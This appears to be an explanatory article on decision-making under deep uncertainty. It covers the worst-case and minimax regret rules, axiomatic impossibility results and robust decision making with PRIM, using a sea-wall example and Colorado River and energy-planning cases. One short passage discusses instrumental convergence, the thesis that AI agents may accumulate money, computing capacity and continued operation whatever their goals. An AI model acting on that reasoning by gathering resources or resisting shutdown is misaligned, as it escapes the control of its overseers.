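# Decision-making under deep uncertainty: robust and adaptive strategies, and whether they amount to power-seeking

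## What is deep uncertainty, and why plan without a forecast?

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a branch of policy analysis for choices whose results depend on things that people cannot forecast or cannot agree on. Planners use its methods for water supply, flood defense, energy, transport and military forces. For example, a coastal town might have to choose between a low sea wall and a high one. Its two advisers agree on the price of each wall and on the damage a flood would do, but one puts the chance of a large rise in sea level at 10 percent and the other at 20 percent. Neither can show that the other is wrong.

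Real disputes over climate policy look much like this. Scientists largely agree that the climate is changing, but they know far less about how much, how fast and with what effect on a given region. They also disagree about whether to assign probabilities to climate scenarios. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) reports that many researchers think uncertainty about emissions rules out reliable probabilities, while others reply that if experts give no numbers, people who know less will supply their own.

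### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the basic distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A gambler can work out the odds of a die from its six equal faces. An insurer cannot calculate the odds of a house fire this way, but can count fires among thousands of similar houses, which makes the losses a predictable yearly cost. Knight thought measurable risk was in effect not uncertainty at all. His example of true uncertainty was a manufacturer deciding whether to spend a large sum on expanding his factory. The manufacturer can make some calculations, but his case is too unlike any other for statistics on factory extensions to help him much.

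Knight accepted that the manufacturer has some odds in mind. He held that business people form an estimate, then estimate how far to trust it, and act on both. He objected that nobody can check such figures against a record of similar cases. Critics of the whole field can therefore ask why people shouldn't write down the rough odds they already have in mind and calculate with them.

In 1957 the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa sorted decisions into classes that textbooks still use. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of decision rules for deep uncertainty, calls Luce and Raiffa's taxonomy the best known. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, an action may lead to several outcomes, each with a known probability. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful".

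For decisions under risk the standard advice is to maximize expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an option is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the low wall costs $20 million and the high wall $50 million. Both hold against a small rise in the sea, but a large rise would overtop the low wall and do $200 million of damage. If the town cares only about money, utility is just cost with a minus sign, and the best option is the one with the lowest expected cost. With a 10 percent chance of a large rise, the sums in millions are:

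Low wall: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (20 + 200) = 40

High wall: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 50

The low wall has the lower expected cost when the probability of a flood is below 15 percent. At 20 percent, its expected cost rises to 60 while the high wall's stays at 50, so the high wall is the better choice. The two expected costs are equal at 15 percent, which is also the average of the advisers' estimates, so averaging the estimates doesn't help the town choose.

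### What makes uncertainty deep

Most people in the field use a definition from RAND, an American policy research institute. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, speak of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of these:

- the models that describe how the system works
- the probabilities of its key variables
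- the value of the possible outcomes

The advisers disagree about probabilities, but the town could disagree about the other items too. Oceanographers may hold rival theories of how ice sheets break up. Residents who agree about how high the water will rise may still argue over whether saving the houses behind the wall is worth losing the beach in front of it. Such disagreement is enough to make a decision deeply uncertain, even when everyone involved feels sure of their own view.

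Being wrong about the model can do more harm than being wrong about a number inside it. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told Congress that he had found "a flaw in the model" by which he understood the economy. He said he was shocked because he had seen considerable evidence for 40 years or more that it worked exceptionally well.

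Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, count any departure from complete determinism as uncertainty and grade it by degree. Statistical uncertainty is the closest to full knowledge. Probabilities describe it well enough, as when the town has long tide records and the sea keeps behaving as it did. Under scenario uncertainty, people can list possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, because they do not understand the mechanism well enough. Analysts then use "what-if" statements, as guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, explains. Recognized ignorance is worse because even the list has a weak basis, though people are aware of that. At the bottom of the scale, people are unaware of their ignorance.

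Authors differ on where uncertainty becomes "deep" on this scale. Marchau and colleagues number the levels and apply the word only to the last, where people face a great many plausible futures or know only that they do not know. In their scheme, choosing a supermarket line is a Level 2 problem, and keeping an umbrella in the car in case of rain deals with Level 3, where a few scenarios cover the possibilities. An encyclopedia entry that Mogensen and Thorstad quote defines deep uncertainty more broadly, to include any case in which people can list several plausible alternatives but cannot rank them by likelihood. The town, with its two sea levels, would qualify under the encyclopedia's definition but probably not under the one Marchau and colleagues use.

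Philosophers and economists use the word unawareness for failing to consider a possible state of the world, action or outcome that bears on a decision. For example, nobody in the town may have considered that the ground under the wall could sink because nearby farms pump out groundwater. Mogensen and Thorstad find it plausible that unawareness characterizes the levels below scenario uncertainty, especially the lowest. Planners can reduce it by having computers generate unfamiliar combinations of circumstances and by asking outsiders for new ones, but they cannot eliminate it. Lempert and colleagues accept that no one can identify in advance every factor that will matter.

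Mogensen and Thorstad raise the argument that unawareness is itself a reason for caution, though they say they are not sure they would endorse it. The argument is that an option that holds up in every future people have thought of may be more likely to survive the ones they have missed. This works only if the missed futures resemble the listed ones in the ways that matter, and the town cannot check that.

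More research does not always reduce uncertainty. It can remove uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not uncertainty that comes from natural variability, such as the difference between one winter's storms and the next. Research can even leave planners less certain for a while because, as Walker and colleagues point out, new knowledge of a complicated process may reveal uncertainties that people had missed or understated.

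### Predict, then act

Lempert and colleagues at RAND call the standard approach "predict-then-act". Analysts predict what each option would lead to, weight the results by their likelihood and recommend the option with the best average. They accept that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a decision where its assumptions hold, and that it has taught climate policymakers a good deal about the trade-off between acting early and acting late. But they object to relying on it for the long term, where no one has a solid basis for the probabilities and the "best" policy is best only if the assumptions behind it turn out right.

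The Channel Tunnel shows how a mistaken forecast can damage a project. Most studies of passenger demand for the rail link between England and France left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry companies. Twenty years after opening in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted, and Marchau and colleagues describe the consequences for the project as devastating. An analyst could have calculated expected utility correctly from those forecasts and still given bad advice, because the forecasts themselves were wrong.

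Better experts might have helped in that case, since rival carriers were not hard to imagine. But Lempert and colleagues cite psychological research showing that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, so polling more of them may only increase confidence in a wrong forecast. They also expect people with a stake in the outcome to choose whichever probabilities support the policy they already want. In the town, the owners of seafront houses would find 20 percent persuasive, and the inland taxpayers 10 percent. RAND's current online introduction, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, adds that predicting first breeds overconfidence among experts and distrust among the public.

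A more careful defence of probability replaces the single figure with a range. The town's advisers could report "between 10 and 20 percent". Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding such imprecise probabilities to Walker's scale, between statistical and scenario uncertainty. Reporting a range is more honest than giving a falsely precise 15 percent, but the town still needs a further rule for choosing a wall, because the low one is cheaper at one end of the range and the high one at the other.

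Methods for planning under deep uncertainty take extra time and money, and many decisions don't need them. Last year's figures are enough to plan mail delivery and garbage collection, for example. Marchau and colleagues think the methods are likely to be worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, planners have many options, and the system is too complicated for experts to link a policy to its results by intuition.

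### Insight without prediction

RAND came to its alternative partly through an argument about war games. In the early 1980s it was putting a great deal of effort into computer simulations of combat to guide decisions on weapons and strategy, but some of its staff distrusted them. In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set sail a few days later. Both sides' forces were known and the voyage left weeks for analysis, so the skeptics challenged the modelers to predict how the war would go. The modelers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give "insight", not predictions. The skeptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

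Britain won the war, though it lost a ship to a missile attack that proved unexpectedly effective. The RAND analysts who went on to develop methods for deep uncertainty later decided that the skeptics had asked the wrong question. The British needed to decide which forces to bring and how to use them, and they could do that without knowing the exact odds of each outcome. A model too crude to predict the war might have helped if analysts had run it many times under different assumptions, for instance about enemy missiles, and looked for the conditions in which a given fleet would fail. That is conjecture about this war, but it describes the later methods fairly well. As Lempert and colleagues describe the change, planners stop asking what the long-term future will bring and instead ask which actions today will be consistent with their long-term interests.

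These methods share three ideas. Robustness is how well an option holds up across many futures, and each method measures it differently. Satisficing means seeking a result that meets a set standard instead of the best possible result. Adaptation means changing a plan as new information comes in, which usually requires preparation.

Suppose an engineer proposes a low wall on foundations wide enough to carry a high one, for $28 million, with the option of raising it later for another $30 million if the sea starts to rise fast. At a 10 percent chance of a large rise, the expected cost is 28 + 0.1 × 30 = $31 million, and at 20 percent it is $34 million. The expandable wall has the lowest expected cost of the three options at any probability between about 5 and 73 percent, so both advisers can support it without settling their disagreement. It also meets a limit such as "never lose more than $60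 million", which the low wall would far exceed. But if the sea hardly rises, the town will have spent $8 million on foundations it did not need. These figures also hold only if somebody notices the rise in time and the money for the extra height is still available.

### From preparation to power

The wide foundations give the town a little more freedom to act in the future. A more anxious town might also build up a reserve fund, buy the land behind the wall, and obtain legal authority to clear that land quickly. Each step would be useful in many futures, but the land and the emergency authority would also give the town power over the people who live there, which the foundations do not. This raises the question of whether an agent that prepares for everything ends up seeking power.

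The question applies to towns, armies and companies, and lately also to AI agents. These are computer systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code, searching the web or directing other programs, with little human guidance at each step. Some researchers expect capable agents to seek power whatever their goals, because money, computing capacity and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. This thesis is known as instrumental convergence. Deep uncertainty might strengthen the tendency to seek power, since an agent that cannot tell which resources it will need has a reason to collect many of them. It might also weaken that tendency. Planners developed their rules for organizations that have limited budgets and answer to other people, and an agent that is content with a good enough result may have little use for more resources.

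## How do the worst-case and minimax regret rules choose?

Around 1950 statisticians proposed two ways of choosing without probabilities. Under Abraham Wald's worst-case rule, also called maximin, planners take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, they work out how far each option could fall short of the best one available, and take the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The economist Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, calls these the two prominent rules for planners who cannot give credible probabilities.

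Suppose the coastal town now considers three futures and has new cost estimates for its walls. The raisable wall is the engineer's low wall on wide foundations. Each figure is a total in millions of dollars, including construction and flood damage.

| Option | Sea rises a little | Sea rises somewhat | Sea rises a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| High wall | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Raisable wall | 6 | 10 | 15 |

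A wall is "dominated" if it costs at least as much as another in every future and more in some. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists against choosing dominated options. The town cannot rule out any of its walls this way, because each is the cheapest in one future.

If the town trusted probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent for the three futures, it could compare expected costs. The low wall's expected cost would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.15 × 12 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.5, compared with 12 for the high wall and 7.05 for the raisable one, so the town would build the low wall.

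### The worst case and the largest regret

Write C(x, s) for the cost of option x in future s. The worst-case rule is:

choose the x with the smallest value of max over s of C(x, s)

The worst-case rule chooses the high wall because its highest possible cost is 12, compared with 15 for the raisable wall and 30 for the low wall. Wald thought this kind of solution was generally reasonable when an experimenter does not know the probabilities or when none exist. The name "maximin" comes from problems stated in benefits, where the planner maximizes the minimum benefit.

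Savage set out his alternative in 1951. The regret of an option in a given future is its cost minus the lowest cost any available option would have had there:

R(x, s) = C(x, s) − min over z of C(z, s)

Minimax regret applies the worst-case rule to regrets, selecting the x that minimizes max over s of R(x, s). If the sea rises a lot, the best the town could have done is 12, so the low wall's regret is 30 − 12 = 18.

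| Option | Regret: a little | Regret: somewhat | Regret: a lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 0 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| High wall | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Raisable wall | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The town now builds the raisable wall. Expected cost, the worst-case rule and minimax regret each lead to a different wall, even though the figures are the same.

The two probability-free rules agree only in special cases, such as when the best achievable result is the same in every future, though people sometimes confuse them. They differ most clearly when some costs have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose that if the sea rises only a little, the town will also spend $30 million on a new harbor, whichever wall it builds. The highest costs become $34 million for the low wall, $42 million for the high wall and $36 million for the raisable wall, so under the worst-case rule the town switches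 to the low wall. The regrets stay the same, because the $30 million is added to the cost of every wall in that future and cancels out when the walls are compared. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives a real example. Britain may or may not heat its homes with hydrogen, and under the worst-case rule the price of hydrogen pipes could determine how many power stations to build.

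Savage himself complained that the worst-case rule is "ultrapessimistic" and can lead people to ignore evidence. Manski's lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, give a medical example. Doctors know how well an old treatment works and test a new one in a trial. As long as the new treatment might actually be worse, any policy of sometimes adopting it has a worse worst case than never adopting it, so doctors who follow the worst-case rule keep the old treatment however well the new one did in the trial. Under minimax regret, they come close to using whichever treatment has the better success rate.

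*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, also calls decisions based on the worst case "often too conservative" and minimax regret less so. Anderson and Zachary compared the rules on made-up problems with three options and two equally likely futures, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. Minimax regret had a real but small advantage, with an average cost of 0.329 compared with 0.343 under the worst-case rule.

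Regret also has a weakness, because it does not measure total cost. If any cost above $12 million would bankrupt the town, it should build the high wall, but the raisable wall's regret of 3 does not reflect the risk of bankruptcy. The town would have to include the harm of bankruptcy in its cost figures before calculating regret.

### How an unwanted option can change the choice

Now suppose a consultant suggests moving the seafront district inland. This would cost the town $25 million if the sea rises a little or somewhat. If it rises a lot, a national relief fund would pay most of the bill and leave the town with only $2 million. The lowest available costs in the three futures are now 4, 10 and 2, so the regrets change:

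| Option | Regret: a little | Regret: somewhat | Regret: a lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 0 | 2 | 28 | 28 |
| High wall | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Raisable wall | 2 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Move inland | 21 | 15 | 0 | 21 |

Under minimax regret, the town switches from the raisable wall to the high one, although the walls cost the same as before and it still doesn't move inland. The relief fund has lowered the best possible cost of a large rise from 12 to 2, which adds 10 to every wall's regret in that future. The raisable wall's largest regret goes from 3 to 13. The high wall had no regret in that future before, so its largest regret goes only from 8 to 10.

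Decision theorists say that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice except to the new option. Expected cost and the worst-case rule satisfy this principle because they score each option only on its own costs. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff called the violation a "very serious" objection. He felt that under a reasonable rule, an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others.

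Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that Chernoff gave no argument beyond that feeling. The economist Amartya Sen had objected in 1993 that such principles are not a sound way to judge a rule without considering the context of the decision. Manski's test is whether the violation makes anyone worse off. When minimax regret selects a single option, that option is never dominated, so a town following the rule cannot choose a wall that does worse than another wall in every future.

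The choice between the two rules depends on whether missing a better result is itself a harm. If the sea rises a lot, the raisable wall would leave the town $13 million worse off than moving inland, and officials who expect a public inquiry may care about that difference. A town that only has to pay its bills has less reason to care, because the raisable wall costs $15 million in that future whether or not moving inland was an option.

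Defenders have also found a weaker principle that minimax regret does satisfy. The economist Jörg Stoye (2011) gave eight axioms that together imply the rule. One of them says that if a new option is never better than the best existing option in any future, adding it cannot make people switch from one existing option to another. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition. Adding the option of moving inland can therefore affect the choice between the other options only because moving would be the cheapest course in one future.

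This is little protection against someone who designs a proposal to influence the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is cheaper than every other option in at least one future, a suitable extra proposal can make it the minimax regret choice. For example, a builder who prefers low walls could add to the original three walls a proposal for a marina that would earn the town $14 million if the sea rises a little and cost it $30 million otherwise. The largest regrets would then be 18 for the low wall, 26 for the high wall, and 20 for both the raisable wall and the marina, so the rule would choose the low wall and the marina would not have to be built.

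Anderson and Zachary warn of such gaming where companies compete to have projects approved. They suggest measuring each option against the median cost in each future instead of the lowest, because one extreme proposal affects the median less. They also show that minimax regret can produce circular preferences when planners compare options two at a time, so that they prefer the second to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third.

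### Why no rule meets every condition

Both rules fail a condition that sounds reasonable, and so does every other rule. In *Games Against Nature*, a RAND memorandum that reached print in 1954, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) listed conditions that a good rule for choosing against an indifferent "nature" might meet, and showed that no rule can meet them all. Most of the conflict comes from three of the conditions. Equal weights, the old practice of treating every future as equally likely, shows how they conflict.

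| Condition | Equal weights | Worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option does not reorder the others | meets | meets | fails |
| Adding one cost to all options in one future changes nothing | meets | fails | meets |
| Listing the same future twice changes nothing | fails | meets | meets |

The worst-case rule meets the condition on added options, because an option's highest cost doesn't depend on which other options are available. It fails the condition on shared costs, as the harbor example showed. Weighting all futures equally fails the condition on listing a future twice. With the town's original table, the average costs are about 15.3, 12 and 10.3, so the raisable wall is best. If an oceanographer then lists the large rise as three separate futures, one for each way the ice sheets might break up, the raisable wall's average goes up to 12.2 and the high wall becomes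 the best choice at 12, even though nothing about the sea has changed.

A small example shows why the conditions conflict. One option costs 4 and 10 in two futures, and another costs 8 and 6. If neither the order of the futures nor the presence of other options matters, planners can rewrite the second option as 6 and 8. If shared costs don't matter either, they can subtract 4 from both options in the first future and 8 from both in the second. The first option then costs 0 and 2, and the second costs 2 and 0. These differ only in order, so the rule must rank the options as equal. The same steps work for any two options with equal totals. A rule that meets these conditions must therefore compare totals, which means giving each future equal weight, and those weights depend on how people divide up the futures.

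Minimizing expected cost with unequal probabilities avoids the clash, because planners who split a future into several can split its probability too. But it treats some futures as more likely than others, and under deep uncertainty nobody can agree on which. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule scores options by a continuous function of their regrets, and adding options never reorders the others, then the rule is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities.

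Later work looked for special cases with fewer conflicts. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight desirable properties, not all of which are met by any commonly used rule. He found conditions on the decision problem under which a repeated form of minimax regret meets all eight. Planners without probabilities still have to decide which shortcomings they can accept in a rule.

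### The worst case over a range of probabilities

Many planners know something about the odds, but not enough to assign a single probability. A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, suggests that people treat such partial knowledge differently from known odds. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he started from a long-standing doubt about whether Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty affects behavior.

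An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and people choose between bets that pay $100:

- Bet I pays on red, and bet II pays on black.
- Bet III pays on red or yellow, and bet IV pays on black or yellow.

According to the *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, people most often prefer I to II and IV to III. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black. Bets III and IV are bets I and II with yellow also winning, so preferring IV to III implies that black is more likely than red. Neither the worst-case rule nor the minimax regret rule explains these preferences. Every bet could pay nothing, and the largest regret within each pair is $100 for both bets, so both rules rate the bets in each pair as tied.

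Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a rule that does fit, in "Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior" (1989). The planner keeps a set P of probability distributions, works out each option's expected result under every one of them, and judges the option by the worst. For costs:

choose the x with the smallest value of max over p in P of Σ p(s) × C(x, s)

The chance of drawing a black ball from the urn is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case, the expected payout is $33 for bet I and $0 for bet II, and $33 for bet III and $67 for bet IV. The worst-case rule therefore favors I over II and IV over III, as most people do.

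Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms. *A Neo-Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (Hart, Modica and Schmeidler, 1990) lists several of them, including that preferences are complete and transitive, and that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome does not reverse the preference between them. Another axiom favors hedging. Someone who is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow may prefer to let a coin toss decide, because the chance of winning is then exactly one third, whatever the urn's mix of black and yellow.

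Suppose the town's advisers agree on a 15 percent chance of a moderate rise but put the chance of a large one anywhere between 5 and 20 percent. The low and raisable walls have their highest expected costs at 20 percent, 10.4 for the low wall and 8.4 for the raisable one. The high wall costs 12 whatever the probability, so the town builds the raisable wall. It would build the low wall instead if the upper end of the range were below about 8 percent, and the high wall if it were above 60 percent. With no limits on the probabilities, the rule becomes Wald's worst-case rule again.

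So people who disagree about the odds must still agree on a range. Anderson and Zachary suggest asking them for a weaker judgment, such as that certain extreme futures are less likely than the central ones. Like Wald's rule, the rule is also sensitive to shared costs. With the $30 million harbor included, the town would switch from the raisable wall to the low one. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) mentions a version that avoids this sensitivity, in which planners minimize the largest average regret over the set. Under that version, the town would again choose the raisable wall.

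### Regret in climate and energy plans

Climate economists and energy planners now use minimax regret. Researchers also measure regret in simulation studies, and some train AI systems to minimize it.

Climate economists have applied the rule to disagreements about values as well as facts. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) treated both the right climate model and the right discount rate as unknown. The discount rate sets how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future. At 2 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today, and at 5 percent as less than $1, so a low rate favors faster cuts in emissions. The analysis pointed to a rate of 2 percent, which equals the median answer in a 2018 survey of experts and is below the 2.5, 3 and 5 percent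 that Cai reports a US government working group using. Manski points out that the model was simple, since it left out uncertainty about future emissions and about the cost of cutting them, and measured welfare by world output regardless of who receives it.

A larger study, *Low-regret pathways for the energy transition under uncertainty* (Wiest, Turan and colleagues, 2026), compares three strategies for Switzerland's plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050. It tests them across 1,000 futures that vary in population, the economy, technology costs, import prices, behavior, climate and weather. One strategy keeps gas boilers and removes the remaining carbon dioxide, one moves early to heat pumps and Alpine solar panels, and one relies on gas until 2040 before switching to electric heating. Regrets are in billions of Swiss francs.

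| Strategy | Average regret | Average in worst 10% of futures | Largest regret | Futures where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and carbon removal | 2.4 | 6.3 | 13.1 | 54% |
| Early electrification | 3.2 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 39% |
| Late switch | 3.0 | 5.5 | 11.6 | 7% |

Minimax regret favors early electrification, although that strategy has the highest average regret. A planner who cares about the average would keep gas, and one who worries about the worst tenth of futures would switch late. The average regrets are small, about 0.5 to 0.6 percent of the average total cost of 505 billion francs. The largest regrets are also weak evidence, because each comes from a single future out of 1,000.

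Wiest and colleagues measured regret against the cheapest pathway their model could find in each future, not against the other two strategies. Adding a fourth strategy would therefore leave the regrets of these three unchanged, which largely removes Chernoff's problem. The benchmark is demanding, though, because the model calculates each cheapest pathway using complete information about that future.

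Minimax regret, which Great Britain's grid operator calls "Least Worst Regret", affects how much electricity capacity the country buys. Too little capacity risks blackouts, and too much wastes money. For the winter of 2019–20, the operator valued each megawatt-hour of lost supply at £17,000 and priced each megawatt of new capacity at £49,000. It considered 19 scenarios, and the rule gave a target of 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios alone determined this figure. The other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. They prove that this is typical when planners choose a single quantity, such as capacity, and conclude that the rule largely replaces the difficulty of choosing probabilities with the difficulty of choosing extreme scenarios.

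The operator, now called NESO, still uses the rule but has begun to add a risk premium to the result. The government's Panel of Technical Experts (2025, 2026) supported a premium in both years. The 2026 panel explains that NESO now relies more on probabilistic simulations and puts fewer scenarios into the regret analysis, so it needs the premium to keep supply as reliable as the year before. In February 2026 the energy department, DESNZ (2026), set a target of 39.4 gigawatts for the main auction for 2029–30, after considering NESO's advice and "wider factors".

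## How does robust decision making test a plan against many futures?

Analysts use the worst-case and minimax regret rules to choose a plan from a completed table. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, deals mainly with the work before that choice. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it. They can start before anyone agrees on how likely each future is. RAND researchers call this order of work "agree-on-decisions", in contrast to "predict-then-act".

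### Framing the problem and running the futures

The people involved begin by listing four things: the uncertainties they cannot control, the actions they could take, the measures they will use to judge results, and the relationships among the other three. A computer model usually represents these relationships.

In the coastal town, the uncertainties might be how far the sea rises this century, how many years of warning the town gets before the water reaches the top of a low wall, and what builders charge. The actions are the three walls. The measure is total cost, and the town decides it can afford no more than $20 million. The model calculates each wall's cost from the sea-level rise, the warning time and the builders' price.

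The model can be useful without predicting what the sea will do. In 1993 Steven Bankes, a RAND analyst, distinguished two uses of models. Some models combine all the known facts into a stand-in for the real world, which people can rely on once they have checked it against the real world. Others are "exploratory" and only work out what would follow from a given set of assumptions. These can help even if nobody can validate them, as in the Falklands example.

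Analysts try to make the futures as varied as possible and include some that match the beliefs of each side in the dispute. They then run every strategy in every future and store the results. With three walls and 1,000 futures, the town would need 3,000 runs.

### How PRIM finds the conditions for failure

Suppose the raisable wall breaks the $20 million limit in 150 of the 1,000 futures. That figure means little on its own, because it depends on which futures the analysts chose. The town would learn more from what the 150 failures have in common. Analysts call the search for these common features scenario discovery. Their usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

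Each future is a point in a space with one axis for each uncertain factor. PRIM starts with a box around all the points and shrinks it:

1. The program tries cutting a thin slice, often about 5 percent of the points, off each side of the box in turn.
2. It makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures inside the box.
3. It repeats these steps until the box holds too few points to be informative.

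Removing the 50 futures with the smallest sea-level rise removes no failures, so 150 of the remaining 950 are failures, or 15.8 percent. Removing the 50 with the longest warning removes two failures, leaving 148 in 950, or 15.6 percent. The program therefore removes the futures with the smallest rise first. The method is called "patient" because it removes only a few futures at a time, which limits the effect of one poor choice.

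After many cuts, the box might contain only futures in which the sea rises more than 1.2 meters and the town has less than eight years' warning. Suppose it holds 160 futures, and 120 of them are failures. Analysts describe the box by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, here 120 of 150, or 80 percent. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures, here 120 of 160, or 75 percent. Shrinking the box further would usually raise density and lower coverage, so analysts compare a series of boxes and pick one. They also favor boxes with few conditions, because a town council can discuss "large rise, short warning" more easily than a scenario with nine conditions.

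PRIM's boxes have straight sides, so they fit badly when failure depends on how two factors combine. PRIM also finds patterns only in factors that the analysts varied, so if nobody thought of the ground sinking under the wall, no box will include it.

### Revising the plan and weighing the trade-offs

The box shows that the raisable wall is most at risk when the warning is short. The town could spend another $1 million to install tide gauges and sign a standing contract with a builder, which would let it raise the wall sooner. The analysts run the revised plan through the same futures and search again for failures. They may repeat these steps several times, and people often change the goals or add options along the way.

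The town eventually has to compare the improved plan with the high wall, which costs $12 million in every future. Suppose the original raisable wall costs an average of $8 million outside the box and $40 million inside it. Its expected cost equals the high wall's if the chance of a large rise with a short warning is 12.5 percent, because 0.875 × 8 + 0.125 × 40 = 12. With the gauges and the contract, the averages are $9 million and $25 million, and the improved plan breaks even with the high wall at about 19 percent.

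People consider probability only at the end, when they can debate how likely that scenario is. A resident who puts the chance at 5 percent and one who puts it at 15 percent can both support the revised plan, although they would have disagreed about the original one.

An early study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert (2000) used this approach to ask whether governments should cut carbon emissions with a tax, with subsidies for clean technology, or with both. Their model had 30 uncertain parameters. They kept 1,611 combinations that reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. A tax alone did best where new technology spread easily and climate damage was small, and a tax with subsidies did best elsewhere. They then used a computer to search for plausible futures that contradicted this conclusion and found none,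 though the search covered only futures that their model could produce.

### Testing rules for the Colorado River

In 2026 the US government used these methods to help write new rules for the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland. The Bureau of Reclamation runs the river's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and, downstream, Lake Mead. The rules for sharing water between them dated from 2007 and were about to expire.

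The states had divided more water than the river now carries. Under a 1922 compact, the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada) each received 7.5 million acre-feet a year. An acre-foot, about 1,230 cubic meters, covers an acre one foot deep. According to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years*, the compact assumed an average inflow of 18 million acre-feet. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) gives an average natural flow of 14.6 million acre-feet for 1906–2024 and 12.4 million since 2000.

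Scientists expect the river to get drier, but they do not know how much or how fast, and they do not agree on how to assign probabilities to the possibilities. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), a draft environmental impact statement published in January, therefore compared five alternatives without a single forecast. The main trade-off was between cutting deliveries to water users and letting the reservoirs fall. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision, Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) summarizes the alternatives, with amounts in millions of acre-feet a year:

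| Alternative | Release from Lake Powell | Largest Lower Basin cut |
|---|---|---|
| No Action | Usually 8.23 | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | Mostly 8.23, at least 7.0 | 1.48 |
| Enhanced Coordination | Depends on both lakes, ten-year flows and deliveries | 3.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 5.0 to 11.0, depending on total storage and recent flows | 4.0 |
| Supply Driven | 65% of the average natural flow over three years | 2.1 |

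Analysts tested each alternative on 400 streamflow traces. A trace is one possible sequence of yearly flows, and these came from five sources:

- 36 replayed the flows of 1988–2023 from different starting years.
- 64 came from climate models.
- 100 combined a long-term drying trend with larger swings from year to year.
- 50 reshuffled the flows of a severe drought in 1576–1600.
- 150 took flows from older climate projections and arranged them in wet and dry spells like those of past centuries.

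They combined each trace with three starting reservoir levels, which made 1,200 futures from 2027 to 2060 for each alternative. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix E. DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) defines robustness as the percentage of these futures in which an alternative meets a goal. To set a goal, analysts choose what to measure, a threshold, which side of the threshold is good, and how often the river system must be on that side. One goal was for Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet in every month. This goal includes a ten-foot margin because at 3,490 feet the dam stops generating power and can release water only through outlets that engineers do not trust for long use.

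The draft statement contains over 100 such analyses, covering 17 kinds of resource, from water deliveries to fish. The bureau also put a version of the model on a public website, where people could design and test their own rules. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies. Their work helped shape the Maximum Operational Flexibility alternative.

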